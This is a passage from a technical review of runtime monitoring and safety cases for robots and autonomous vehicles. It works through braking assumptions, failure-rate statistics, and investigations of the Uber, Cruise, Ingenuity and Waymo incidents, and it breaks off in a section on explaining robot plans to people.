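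Writing all these checks is a lot of work, taking more than 2,700 lines of code for the driving robot, compared with about 1,100 for the programs that drove it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, doubt that designers can capture every assumption behind a sophisticated robot, because the number may be "staggeringly large". Cao and colleagues found that a subset may be enough, as the sensor checks alone predicted the outcome well in the driving task. Pedersen and Crandall (2023) used the method to choose among several behaviours. In *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning*, Pedersen and Crandall (2025) generated the checks automatically, though for simpler decision problems than controlling a robot.

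### What engineers can learn from an alarm

Suppose a robot arm is about to put a glass on a shelf that is already full. Depending on the method, the engineers might receive one of these alarms:

| Source of the envelope | Possible alarm | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Record of facts | "The shelf has a free space" is false | A false fact |
| Safety rules | Step 4 violates "never stack glasses" | A broken rule |
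| List of assumptions | "All objects are visible" holds poorly, and the chance of success is 35% | A poorly met assumption |
| Past runs of a learned policy | The score is 0.82 and the threshold 0.75, probably a failed placement | An anomaly and its likely type |

A false fact is the easiest to follow up, because engineers have only one measurement and one precondition to check. When a rule is broken, they have to check both the plan and the formula, since a language model may have translated the rule wrongly. A poorly met assumption may be only a symptom of a fault elsewhere. In Cao and colleagues' driving task, a noisy camera often made the wheels appear faulty too, so an engineer who trusted the first alarm might have repaired a working wheel.

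Engineers learn least from an anomaly, because they have only a score, a guess at the type of failure and perhaps a video, and must work out the cause themselves. But an anomaly detector can respond to problems that nobody wrote down. If the shelf is wet and the glass begins to slide, the score may rise even if none of the lists mentions water, because the network's internal signals no longer resemble those of a successful run.

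## Safety cases: tracing an alarm to a design assumption

When a monitor raises an alarm, engineers have to find out which of their conclusions about safety no longer hold. They can do this quickly only if they have written down how they reached those conclusions. They record this reasoning in a safety case, which Hawkins and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

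### Where assumptions sit in the argument

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published version 3 of the notation's standard in 2021. The table applies the notation's main elements to the robot that drives at 1.5 m/s and needs 2.4 metres of separation from people on a dry floor.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot does not run into anyone while it is moving |
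| Strategy | Show that the robot can always stop before it reaches a person |
| Supporting claim | At 1.5 m/s, a separation of 2.4 m is enough |
| Context | Ground-floor corridors, with staff and visitors on foot |
| Assumption | The floor is dry, so the robot can brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| Evidence | Brake tests, sensor tests and the proof of the separation formula |

In a safety case diagram, evidence sits below the claim it supports, while an assumption sits beside the claim or strategy that depends on it, with nothing underneath to support it. If the case assumes a dry floor and the floor turns out to be wet, the brake tests are still correct, but they no longer justify a separation of 2.4 metres.

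An assumption in the diagram may still be false. In one of the SCSC's examples, the argument that the designers have eliminated every hazard rests on the assumption that they have identified all the credible ones, which no sensor can confirm. Other assumptions are easier to support. When the SCSC translates the notation into a more formal model, an assumption becomes a claim labelled "assumed", which engineers can turn into an ordinary claim if they find evidence for it.

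The York guidance's pattern for a safety case splits the top claim into two, one about operation inside the intended conditions and one about operation outside them. The safety case for the dry-floor robot must therefore also cover what the robot does on a wet floor.

### A record for each assumption

The diagram links the braking assumption to the claims that need it, but not to the software that measures braking. Engineers can connect the two with a record like this one:

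| Entry | Braking assumption |
|---|---|
| Source | Brake tests on the dry floor |
| Claims that rest on it | 2.4 m is enough; the robot does not run into anyone |
| Monitor | Deceleration achieved whenever the robot requests at least 2 m/s² |
| Threshold | Below 2 m/s² in any such stop |
| Response | Limit the speed to 0.9 m/s within one second |
| Owner | The site's safety manager, who decides when to lift the limit |

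*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a similar list and adds the signal's update rate. It also recommends specifying what happens when the monitor fails, for example because its data are out of date.

The entry for the monitor has to be precise, because a robot can request a gentle deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and achieve it on a floor that may still be too slippery for an emergency stop. A robot that only stops gently never tests the assumption, so the operators might schedule one full-braking test each morning.

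*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing each monitor's identifier into the diagram, so that a program can match an entry in the robot's log with the claims it affects.

Naming the source of each assumption also helps people find mistakes in the record. Autonomy and Verification's *Other O1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.3 Assumptions*, part of an example safety case for a hypothetical nuclear robot, limits the complexity of the robot's decision program because formal checking could take more than 24 hours beyond 100,000 states. Engineers are supposed to estimate the number of states by adding up the program's events and actions and squaring the sum, and the stated limit is a sum of 16. But 17 squared is only 289, far below 100,000, while two to the power of 17 is 131,072, so somebody probably wrote the formula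 the wrong way round. An engineer who relied on the formula as written could approve a program with 300 events and actions, because 300 squared is 90,000.

### From weak braking to a collision claim

Suppose the dry-floor robot requests 2 m/s² and slows at only 1.4 m/s². The engineers can follow the alarm through the safety case:

1. The monitor's identifier leads to the record. The measurement contradicts the assumption that the robot can brake at 2 m/s².
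2. The record leads to the claim that 2.4 metres is enough. At 1.4 m/s², the separation formula requires about 3.1 metres, so this claim is false.
3. That claim supports the top claim that the robot does not run into anyone. If someone walked towards the robot and it began to react at 2.4 metres, they would collide while the robot was still moving at about 0.6 m/s.

Nobody has been hurt, so the top claim may have been true so far. But the safety case no longer supports that claim, so the robot cannot continue at 1.5 m/s on that basis. The engineers also have to check every other claim that uses the same braking rate, such as one about stopping before walls.

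The robot has to respond before anyone has studied the diagram. Braking at 1.4 m/s², it could keep to 2.4 metres of separation by slowing to about 1.2 m/s. But the floor ahead may be worse, so the designers set the limit in advance at 0.9 m/s, based on the wet-floor figure of 1 m/s². Journeys then take two-thirds longer. The safety case needs to reflect this limit while it is in force. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, recommend stating such interim restrictions at the top level of the argument.

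The permanent change depends on the cause. If several robots brake badly at the same spot, the floor is probably the cause. If one robot brakes badly everywhere, its tyres or brakes probably need attention. The cause may also be a loose accelerometer, in which case the engineers document why the alarm was wrong and restore the old speed.

Suppose the weak stops all happened outside the kitchen, shortly after cleaning. The hospital could change the operating conditions by keeping robots away for an hour after mopping. Or the designers could change the robot by fitting tyres that let it brake at 2 m/s² on a wet floor, or a sensor that detects people from more than 4.1 metres away. Each solution adds an assumption that needs its own record. Keeping robots away after mopping, for example, works only if the cleaners report every time they mop.

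### Deriving monitors from the argument

The braking trace works because someone had already decided to monitor deceleration. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose a systematic way to make that decision. Before the system enters service, engineers ask what could undermine each element of the safety argument in operation. For each answer, they specify what to monitor, how to judge the result and what triggers a response.

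They illustrate this with the component of a self-driving car that detects objects. Their table has nine entries, including these:

| Part of the argument | What could undermine it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The component meets its safety requirement | Cars miss more pedestrians in service than in tests | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone replaces a sensor or processor | Notice of the change |
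| Engineers developed the software soundly | A car runs a different version | An unapproved version is running |

Engineers who started from the car's available sensor data might have thought of the first entry but missed the other two. Those two need change reports and version checks, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count as monitors.

The first trigger would be hard to use. A car's detections don't show which pedestrians it missed, so someone has to find the misses with another sensor or in recordings. The number of misses also varies by chance. Suppose the tests found one miss per 1,000 miles and the true rate stayed the same. About a quarter of all 1,000-mile stretches would still contain two or more misses and set off the alarm. A fleet would have to drive roughly 400,000 miles to distinguish a 10% increase from chance with reasonable confidence.

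The nine entries show that the method can produce specific monitors, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy did not run any of them on a car. They planned further case studies by independent engineers, which would test whether other people find the same gaps.

### Comparing predicted and observed failure rates

Some assumptions are numbers from a handbook or a supplier, such as how often a component fails. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat propose checking these numbers against failures in service. For each chosen component, a safety contract records the predicted failure rate and the highest rate at which the hazard would still be acceptably unlikely. It also refers to the relevant parts of the safety argument and of the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to a hazard. If the observed rate exceeds the maximum, engineers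 follow these references to find what to reassess.

Jaradat and Punnekkat analyzed a hazard in which a warehouse vehicle loses its ability to detect obstacles while moving. The vehicle has two laser scanners, and either can detect obstacles alone, so each could fail about 8,000 times as often as predicted before the hazard became too likely. The vehicle has only one control system, which could fail at most 8.5 times as often as predicted. The wiring that powers it could fail at most 1.6 times as often, but the example contract covers the control system.

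The contract allows the control system 3.41 × 10⁻¹² dangerous failures an hour. At that rate, 1,000 vehicles running day and night would average one failure in more than 33,000 years. A single failure would therefore break the contract. But years without failures would be weak evidence that the rate is that low. Ten years without one would show only, with 90% confidence, that the rate is below 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, a limit more than 7,000 times the permitted rate.

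The permitted rate is so small partly because the example compares the probability of failure in a year with a limit that applies to one hour, which makes the requirement for the whole function 8,760 times too strict. Jaradat and Punnekkat had no field data for the vehicle, so their example shows the links between a failure and the argument, but not how often those links would help in practice.

### One requirement traced to verified code

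Engineers can also follow the links in the other direction, from a written requirement to the code that enforces it. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this in *Safe-ROS* for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. An earlier hazard analysis had called for a safe distance from obstacles, and the team turned this into a specific requirement that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

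The team wrote the requirement in structured English, which a tool translated into a temporal logic formula. They then wrote a small safety program with one rule that sends a stop command when an obstacle is too close. A model checker explored every possible run of this program and confirmed that it satisfied the formula. A second program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero after a stop command. The team proved that a model of this second program always makes the replacement.

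Finally, the team tested the robot in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory, where they moved obstacles while it was driving. It stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In the simulation, the safety program stopped the robot so often that the team changed the navigation software's settings to keep routes away from walls.

The proof is weaker than the requirement. The model checker cannot handle deadlines, so the requirement's "immediately" became "eventually" in the proof, and a program that waited an hour before stopping the robot would pass. The safety program also records the robot as stopped right after sending the stop command, and the proof is about that record. Only the tests showed that the wheels stopped.

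The figure of 5 centimetres also depends on an assumption about speed. With the dry-floor robot's brakes and reaction time, a robot can stop within that distance only if it is moving at 0.2 m/s or less.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their safety program shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both programs. They traced one requirement to working code, which is more than has been done with the other two methods, but they did not build a safety argument for the whole robot.

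### What 600 clean runs can show

A monitor's logs can also support an assumption. Suppose robots complete 600 runs and the braking monitor never records a violation. If violations occurred in 0.5% of runs, the chance of 600 clean runs would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 0.5% per run. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this bound.

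A fleet that makes 600 runs a week could still have three violations a week at that rate. Reducing the bound to 0.05% would require about 6,000 clean runs.

The calculation requires the runs to be independent and comparable, and each run must give the monitor a chance to detect a violation. If these conditions fail, 600 runs may contain much less evidence:

| What the logs contain | Evidence that counts | 95% upper bound |
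|---|---|---|
| 600 independent, comparable runs | 600 runs | 0.5% of runs |
| Hard braking in only 60 runs | 60 hard stops | 5% of hard stops |
| Runs on 20 days, with the same floor conditions all day | 20 days | 14% of days |
| A wet floor in only 30 runs | 30 wet runs | 10% of wet runs |

The third row assumes that all runs on the same day would have had the same result. They may differ somewhat, so the evidence is equivalent to between 20 and 600 independent runs.

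Runs also stop being comparable when a change to the robot or the building, such as new tyres or a different floor polish, alters the braking. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly warns that software updates may invalidate safety assumptions. It recommends linking incident reports, maintenance histories and configuration records to the original hazard analysis. Without the configuration records, nobody could tell which of the 600 runs still apply.

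Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, deal with varying conditions by estimating reliability separately for each situation, such as rain at night, and weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs. They tried this on a program that detects people and vehicles in road images. A single estimate for all conditions hid situations where the program performed poorly or had little data.

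This approach needs more data. Three yes-or-no conditions create eight situations, so engineers would need 4,800 clean runs to reach the 0.5% bound in all of them. They still have to assume that runs within a situation are alike.

### Missing assumptions, ambiguous alarms and old documents

A trace, like a monitor, covers only assumptions that somebody recorded. If nobody thought of visitors on scooters, for example, the braking monitor would not react to one.

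The same problem affects the safety performance indicators required by UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes monitoring the indicators themselves, because a claim can be false even while its indicator stays within the threshold. If an accident happens and none of the indicators for the lower-level claims gave a warning, the engineers know that the set of indicators has a gap.

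This check would reveal the missing assumption about scooters, but possibly only after a collision. Near misses could reveal it earlier if the robot recorded them. Ratiu and colleagues also suggest checking whether new alarms arrive before engineers have analysed the old ones, and whether the same alarm returns after a supposed fix. They had not yet tested these checks.

Another difficulty is that the links show which claims an alarm undermines, but not what caused it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give several possible explanations for an increase in missed pedestrians. The surroundings may differ from those in the tests, one of several subsystems may be performing badly, or the engineers may have set the trigger wrongly. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region. A speed limit can reduce the risk in all of these cases, so there is good reason to impose it first. But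 engineers who choose a permanent fix before they know the cause might retrain a detector when the fault is a misaligned camera.

The documents also go out of date. Suppose a technician lowers the braking threshold to 1.6 m/s² to stop nuisance alarms and does not update the safety case. When the robot later slows at 1.7 m/s², no alarm sounds, although the claim about 2.4 metres is false. A program could catch this mistake by comparing the threshold in the software with the one in the record. Keeping the whole argument current is much more work. A survey by Cârlan and Gallina, cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues, found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error.

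### Updating a safety case in service

The York guidance covers only what engineers do before a system enters service. Researchers have proposed several methods for managing safety during operation.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues suggested extracting the assumptions from a safety case into a model that the robot can consult while it works. A second model would describe how the robot's own parts should behave. For example, if a sensor that should update 20 times a second manages only 10, the robot could stop using it or notify an operator. The robot would detect when it was leaving the conditions for which people had certified it, but it would not recertify itself after a change. Fisher and colleagues described this design but did not test it.

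*ACCESS* (2024) keeps the safety case separate from the robot's controls. Engineers choose which parts of the safety case need live data, and a program re-evaluates those parts during operation. The program reports whether they are still valid but does not issue commands, so an evaluation error cannot directly change what the robot does.

In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, a violated assumption reopens the claims linked to its monitor. Each claim carries an estimate of the work needed to renew its evidence, which helps engineers prioritize. So far the team has built only the part that operates before deployment. This part automatically redraws sections of the argument when results from one of the team's two verification tools change, but engineers update the links to the other tool by hand.

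Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give a claim a numerical level of confidence instead of marking it as valid or reopened. They tested this on a simulated car that detects traffic cones. In earlier tests, its detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During the simulation, a program examined ten camera frames at a time and counted those in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence rose slowly while the program found no such frames and dropped at once when it did.

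The simulator supplied the true number of cones, which a car on a real road would not have. The method also treats each group of ten frames as independent of the others, although neighbouring groups may show almost the same scene. Its confidence level is therefore better for prompting a review than for estimating the chance of an accident.

All of these proposals still require a decision about how urgent a change is. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft proposal without a trial, distinguishes sudden departures from the permitted conditions, which need an immediate safe response, from gradual drift, which calls for recertification or new operating conditions. The braking alarm may require both responses. The robot has to slow down at once on the first wet patch, but if the floor becomes a little smoother every month, somebody has to revise the assumed braking rate.

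Software can safely tighten a limit without approval, provided that slowing down creates no new hazard. Relaxing a limit is riskier because a faulty sensor or a misleading run of good results could then make the robot less safe, so an engineer should review the evidence first. A large fleet could produce a lot of evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that live data can overwhelm the people who maintain a safety case, and that common standards and reliable tools for revising the argument automatically do not yet exist.

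## Accident investigations and operating records

Engineers writing a safety case start from a list of assumptions and ask what would happen if one failed, while accident investigators work back from what happened to the assumption that failed. Investigators find some assumptions that nobody had listed, and others that were common knowledge among the people who worked with the robot but were not accounted for in its design.

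### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit, and the car was on a mapped route at a permitted speed, so it was inside the operating domain Uber had defined.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted the woman. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

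| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
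| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, when she was about 107 metres away. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Those positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, however the software classified her. Uber's designers had also made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk, so even if the software had classified her correctly, it would have needed to track her without interruption to predict that she would cross.

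When the software finally predicted a collision, it paused for one second. Uber had programmed this pause before any emergency manoeuvre because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent braking. The operator was supposed to react during that second, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 63 km/h.

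Removing the pause alone would still have left the car travelling at 50 to 55 km/h at impact, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Without that limit, if the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have slowed to about 28 km/h by the point of impact, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

The car had another emergency braking system, which Volvo had installed at the factory. Uber switched it off during autonomous driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy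 also found that the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

The last monitor was the operator, who had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed the recordings of her before the crash.

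The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a monitor that checked only for faulty components would not have raised an alarm. Uber's trainers knew about jaywalking, a hazard that the software's designers had left out. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters.

Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, with an operator who could step in on every trip. If those trips were independent and free of failures, the failure rate would be below 0.006% per trip with 95% confidence, but that rate would apply to the software together with an attentive operator.

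After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It removed the pause, let the braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's system on. It also put a second person in each car and cut the maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that the changes fixed this failure, but it gives little evidence about other situations the designers may have left out. The NTSB could not determine whether the woman had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

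### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then injured her further by carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, and had nobody on board. A human driver in the next lane had hit the woman on a crosswalk, throwing her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her some 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

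Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission includes Exponent's partly redacted analysis. The software chose its response to a collision partly based on where the impact had occurred. It should have chosen an emergency stop for this collision, but it registered a side impact and chose the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

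The software worked out the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. At that moment the woman was lying so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car instead of in front of it. Even with this error, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid place to stop. If either the point of impact or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

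A check on wheel speeds eventually stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a loss of driving ability. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The check was designed to catch malfunctions in the car, not to detect a person underneath it. Like the progress checks that Cao and colleagues tested, it responded to a problem nobody had listed, but slowly. The car had been dragging the woman for about four seconds before it began to stop.

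Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should not have moved without permission from Cruise's remote staff, because its recent data showed that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. The staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman also objects to the industry's term for the end of such a manoeuvre, a "minimal risk condition". The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and nobody has to show that the risk is as low as it could be.

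It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman in the first place. Exponent calculated that it would have missed her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before. Koopman concludes that the car could physically have stopped in time. But the woman had only just landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so the car would have needed to react instantly. Exponent thought that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it.

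Koopman's case is stronger for the seconds before that. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, it predicted paths for her and the other driver that were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked only whether either path would cross the car's own. It relied on an implicit assumption that a collision between other people would not reach the car's lane. Some Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical", but the car could have slowed down without predicting where she would land.

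As in Tempe, the investigators found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise then took its whole driverless fleet off the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Exponent did not determine how much less severe the woman's injuries would have been if the car had braked earlier. The update also has no long operating record, so nobody knows how often the new response would have left a car standing in a dangerous place. Cruise had gone out of business by the time the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation in January 2025.

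### A helicopter over smooth sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter estimated its movement over Mars by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*, engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly ground, and it was more than adequate for the first five flights. The helicopter crashed on its 72nd flight, in January 2024, over much smoother terrain than the system was designed for. Pictures that arrived six days later showed severe damage to its rotor blades.

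A warning had come a few weeks earlier, on 22 December 2023, when Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of almost featureless sand it had flown over. NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* reports that the navigation system had trouble tracking the ground on that flight and that the helicopter landed roughly.

The investigators had no flight recorder to recover and no witnesses. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, considered several explanations compatible with the data and thought the most likely was that the ground had too little texture for the navigation system. Grip added at a conference in December 2024 that steep local slopes might have contributed, SpaceNews reported. Investigators still have not determined how much the slopes contributed, and they cannot inspect the wreck.

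Engineers could monitor the texture assumption by counting the features the camera is tracking. But if the count falls over a wide field of sand, the alarm comes too late for a good fallback, because the helicopter has to land with the same camera over the same sand. They would do better to check pictures of the ground before take-off and plan a route over rocks. The operators might still have accepted the risk on a mission that had already gone far beyond its original five flights. The crash ended the mission, so they could not test a change on a later flight.

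### Waymo cars in a construction closure

In early November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another Waymo car apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that repeated incursions put construction workers in imminent danger.

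Waymo then stopped using freeways anywhere in the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The failed assumption was presumably that the cars could recognise a closed road and stay out of it. The DMV's stated reasons describe what the cars did, but the technical cause has not been established. The cars may have missed the cones and signs. They may have detected them but relied on a map that showed the lane as open, or identified the closure correctly and planned a bad route around it. Each of these failures would need a different monitor, and a better cone detector would not prevent the third.

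Waymo had already tried to fix the problem after its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May 2026, when it accepted restrictions, took corrective action and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Ratiu and colleagues suggested checking whether the same alarm returns after a supposed fix, and here it did. Either the first correction did not address the cause, or the November closures differed from the May ones in a way that mattered. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its new correction works, which is hard without driving past real freeway closures. Simulations and staged closures could supply part of the evidence.

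### Low averages and rare failures

The ban came when Waymo's overall record looked very good. The company has reported far fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars than for human drivers.

The two facts do not conflict. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over 300 million miles and a company's robotaxis had 200, a reduction of 80%. If the robotaxis also had a fault that injured somebody once every 100 million miles, the fault would add about three crashes, and the reduction would still round to 80%. The overall crash rate includes all causes, so it falls if the cars avoid many ordinary collisions, even if they handle one rare situation worse than any attentive person would. If a car enters a construction closure but hits nobody, the count of injury crashes does not include the incident.

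A rare failure may also not have happened yet. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million. Cruise should have expected a clean record even with the fault, because the chance of driving five million miles without such a collision was 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower.

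As with the 600 clean runs in the braking example, only miles in the relevant conditions count. Suppose a failure never occurred in 300 million miles, but only one mile in 10,000 runs past a freeway closure. The record contains 30,000 relevant miles, and the failure could still happen as often as once every 10,000 of them. To learn how well its cars handle closures, Waymo would have to count how many they encountered and how many they entered.

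Past incidents can also mislead engineers about which risks to address first. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car had struck something in only two, once a bent bollard and once a parked car. An engineer who set priorities from this list would have worked on rear-end collisions.

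The averages are still useful to a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets. For that decision, Waymo's comparison is more relevant than any single crash, provided the human drivers in it are comparable. But it cannot justify a particular safety envelope, because it does not test the envelope's assumptions separately.

### How incidents become evidence

In three of these four cases, people had seen the assumption fail before the final incident. Uber's operators had met jaywalkers, Ingenuity had landed roughly over sand, and Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in May. The investigations mostly revealed hazards that were already known but had not led to an adequate change. A record for each assumption, with a named owner, might have given people a place to report those warnings. The Cruise crash is the best example of an unexpected combination, but the designers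 could still have anticipated errors in the map.

Four cases are too few to show how common such failures are, and they were studied only because of their consequences. If the woman in Tempe had crossed two seconds earlier, the software would have made the same errors, but probably nobody would have investigated. Uber's cars may have misclassified many other pedestrians who crossed safely. Engineers can find some of these cases by searching the logs for objects whose classification keeps changing, but only after they have learned from an accident what to search for.

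For the same reason, incidents are a poor basis for comparing fallbacks. The Cruise car caused harm by pulling over. Other cars may have protected passengers by getting out of traffic after a minor collision, but those successes rarely prompt an investigation. A designer who banned the manoeuvre because of one terrible case could make the average collision more dangerous. To judge the manoeuvre, Cruise would have needed a record of every time its cars pulled over and what happened next.

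Successes are also hard to interpret. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes that engineers had planned with AI and tested on a simulated rover before transmission, a sensible precaution because nobody can intervene quickly on Mars. But a successful drive doesn't show whether the simulation would have caught a dangerous plan, since the plan may have been safe anyway. To measure how well the check works, the engineers would have to give the simulation some faulty plans and count how many it rejected.

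Much of the evidence also comes from the companies whose robots failed. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, was working for both Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. The NTSB also depended on Uber for most of its data, but it found that the car's recorded movements agreed with data from Volvo's separate modules.

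More than 100 Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman, but the company left this out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA. Anyone who relied on those reports would have blamed the other driver and had no reason to examine the fallback.

Sources can differ even on simple counts. Quinn Emanuel's report, citing Cruise, describes the October crash as the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of them with injuries, among 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians that Cruise had identified. The figures may cover different periods or kinds of driving. The NHTSA summary also states that the car took avoiding action in all five collisions. The car did brake and steer in the October crash, but the count does not show whether a car then stayed where it was or drove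 on.

Independent investigations take time. The NTSB adopted its Tempe report 20 months after the crash and 11 months after Uber had resumed testing. The NTSB is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. NHTSA began its own inquiry into that crash in January 2026. Until investigators establish a cause, operators have to choose interim limits without knowing which assumption failed. Waymo's withdrawal from every freeway is one such limit, and it rules out many journeys on which its cars would have met no construction.

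## Studies of explanations: telling people why a robot stopped or changed its plan

Accident investigators can spend months on a robot's data, but a nurse who finds the hospital delivery robot waiting in a recess needs an explanation within seconds. She may want to know why it stopped, why it chose this plan over another, or what would have to change for it to continue. She may also suspect that the robot's information is wrong. Each of these concerns needs a different kind of answer, and researchers have tested only some of the answers on people.

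### What people ask about plans

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". About 90% of all the questions were contrastive, meaning the person was comparing a decision with an alternative, often without naming it. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a particular action.

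People who do not yet know the planning model may ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues describe an automated drilling project in which users at first mostly asked how the model worked, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about individual actions.

### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Suppose the hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward. The main corridor is 120 metres long and a side route is 180 metres, so at 1 m/s they take two and three minutes. On the robot's map, a trolley in the main corridor leaves only 1.3 metres free beside the robot, less than the required 1.5. A porter could move the trolley, but the planning model allows five minutes for that, so the robot takes the side route. A nurse who doesn't know about the trolley asks why it isn't using the main corridor.

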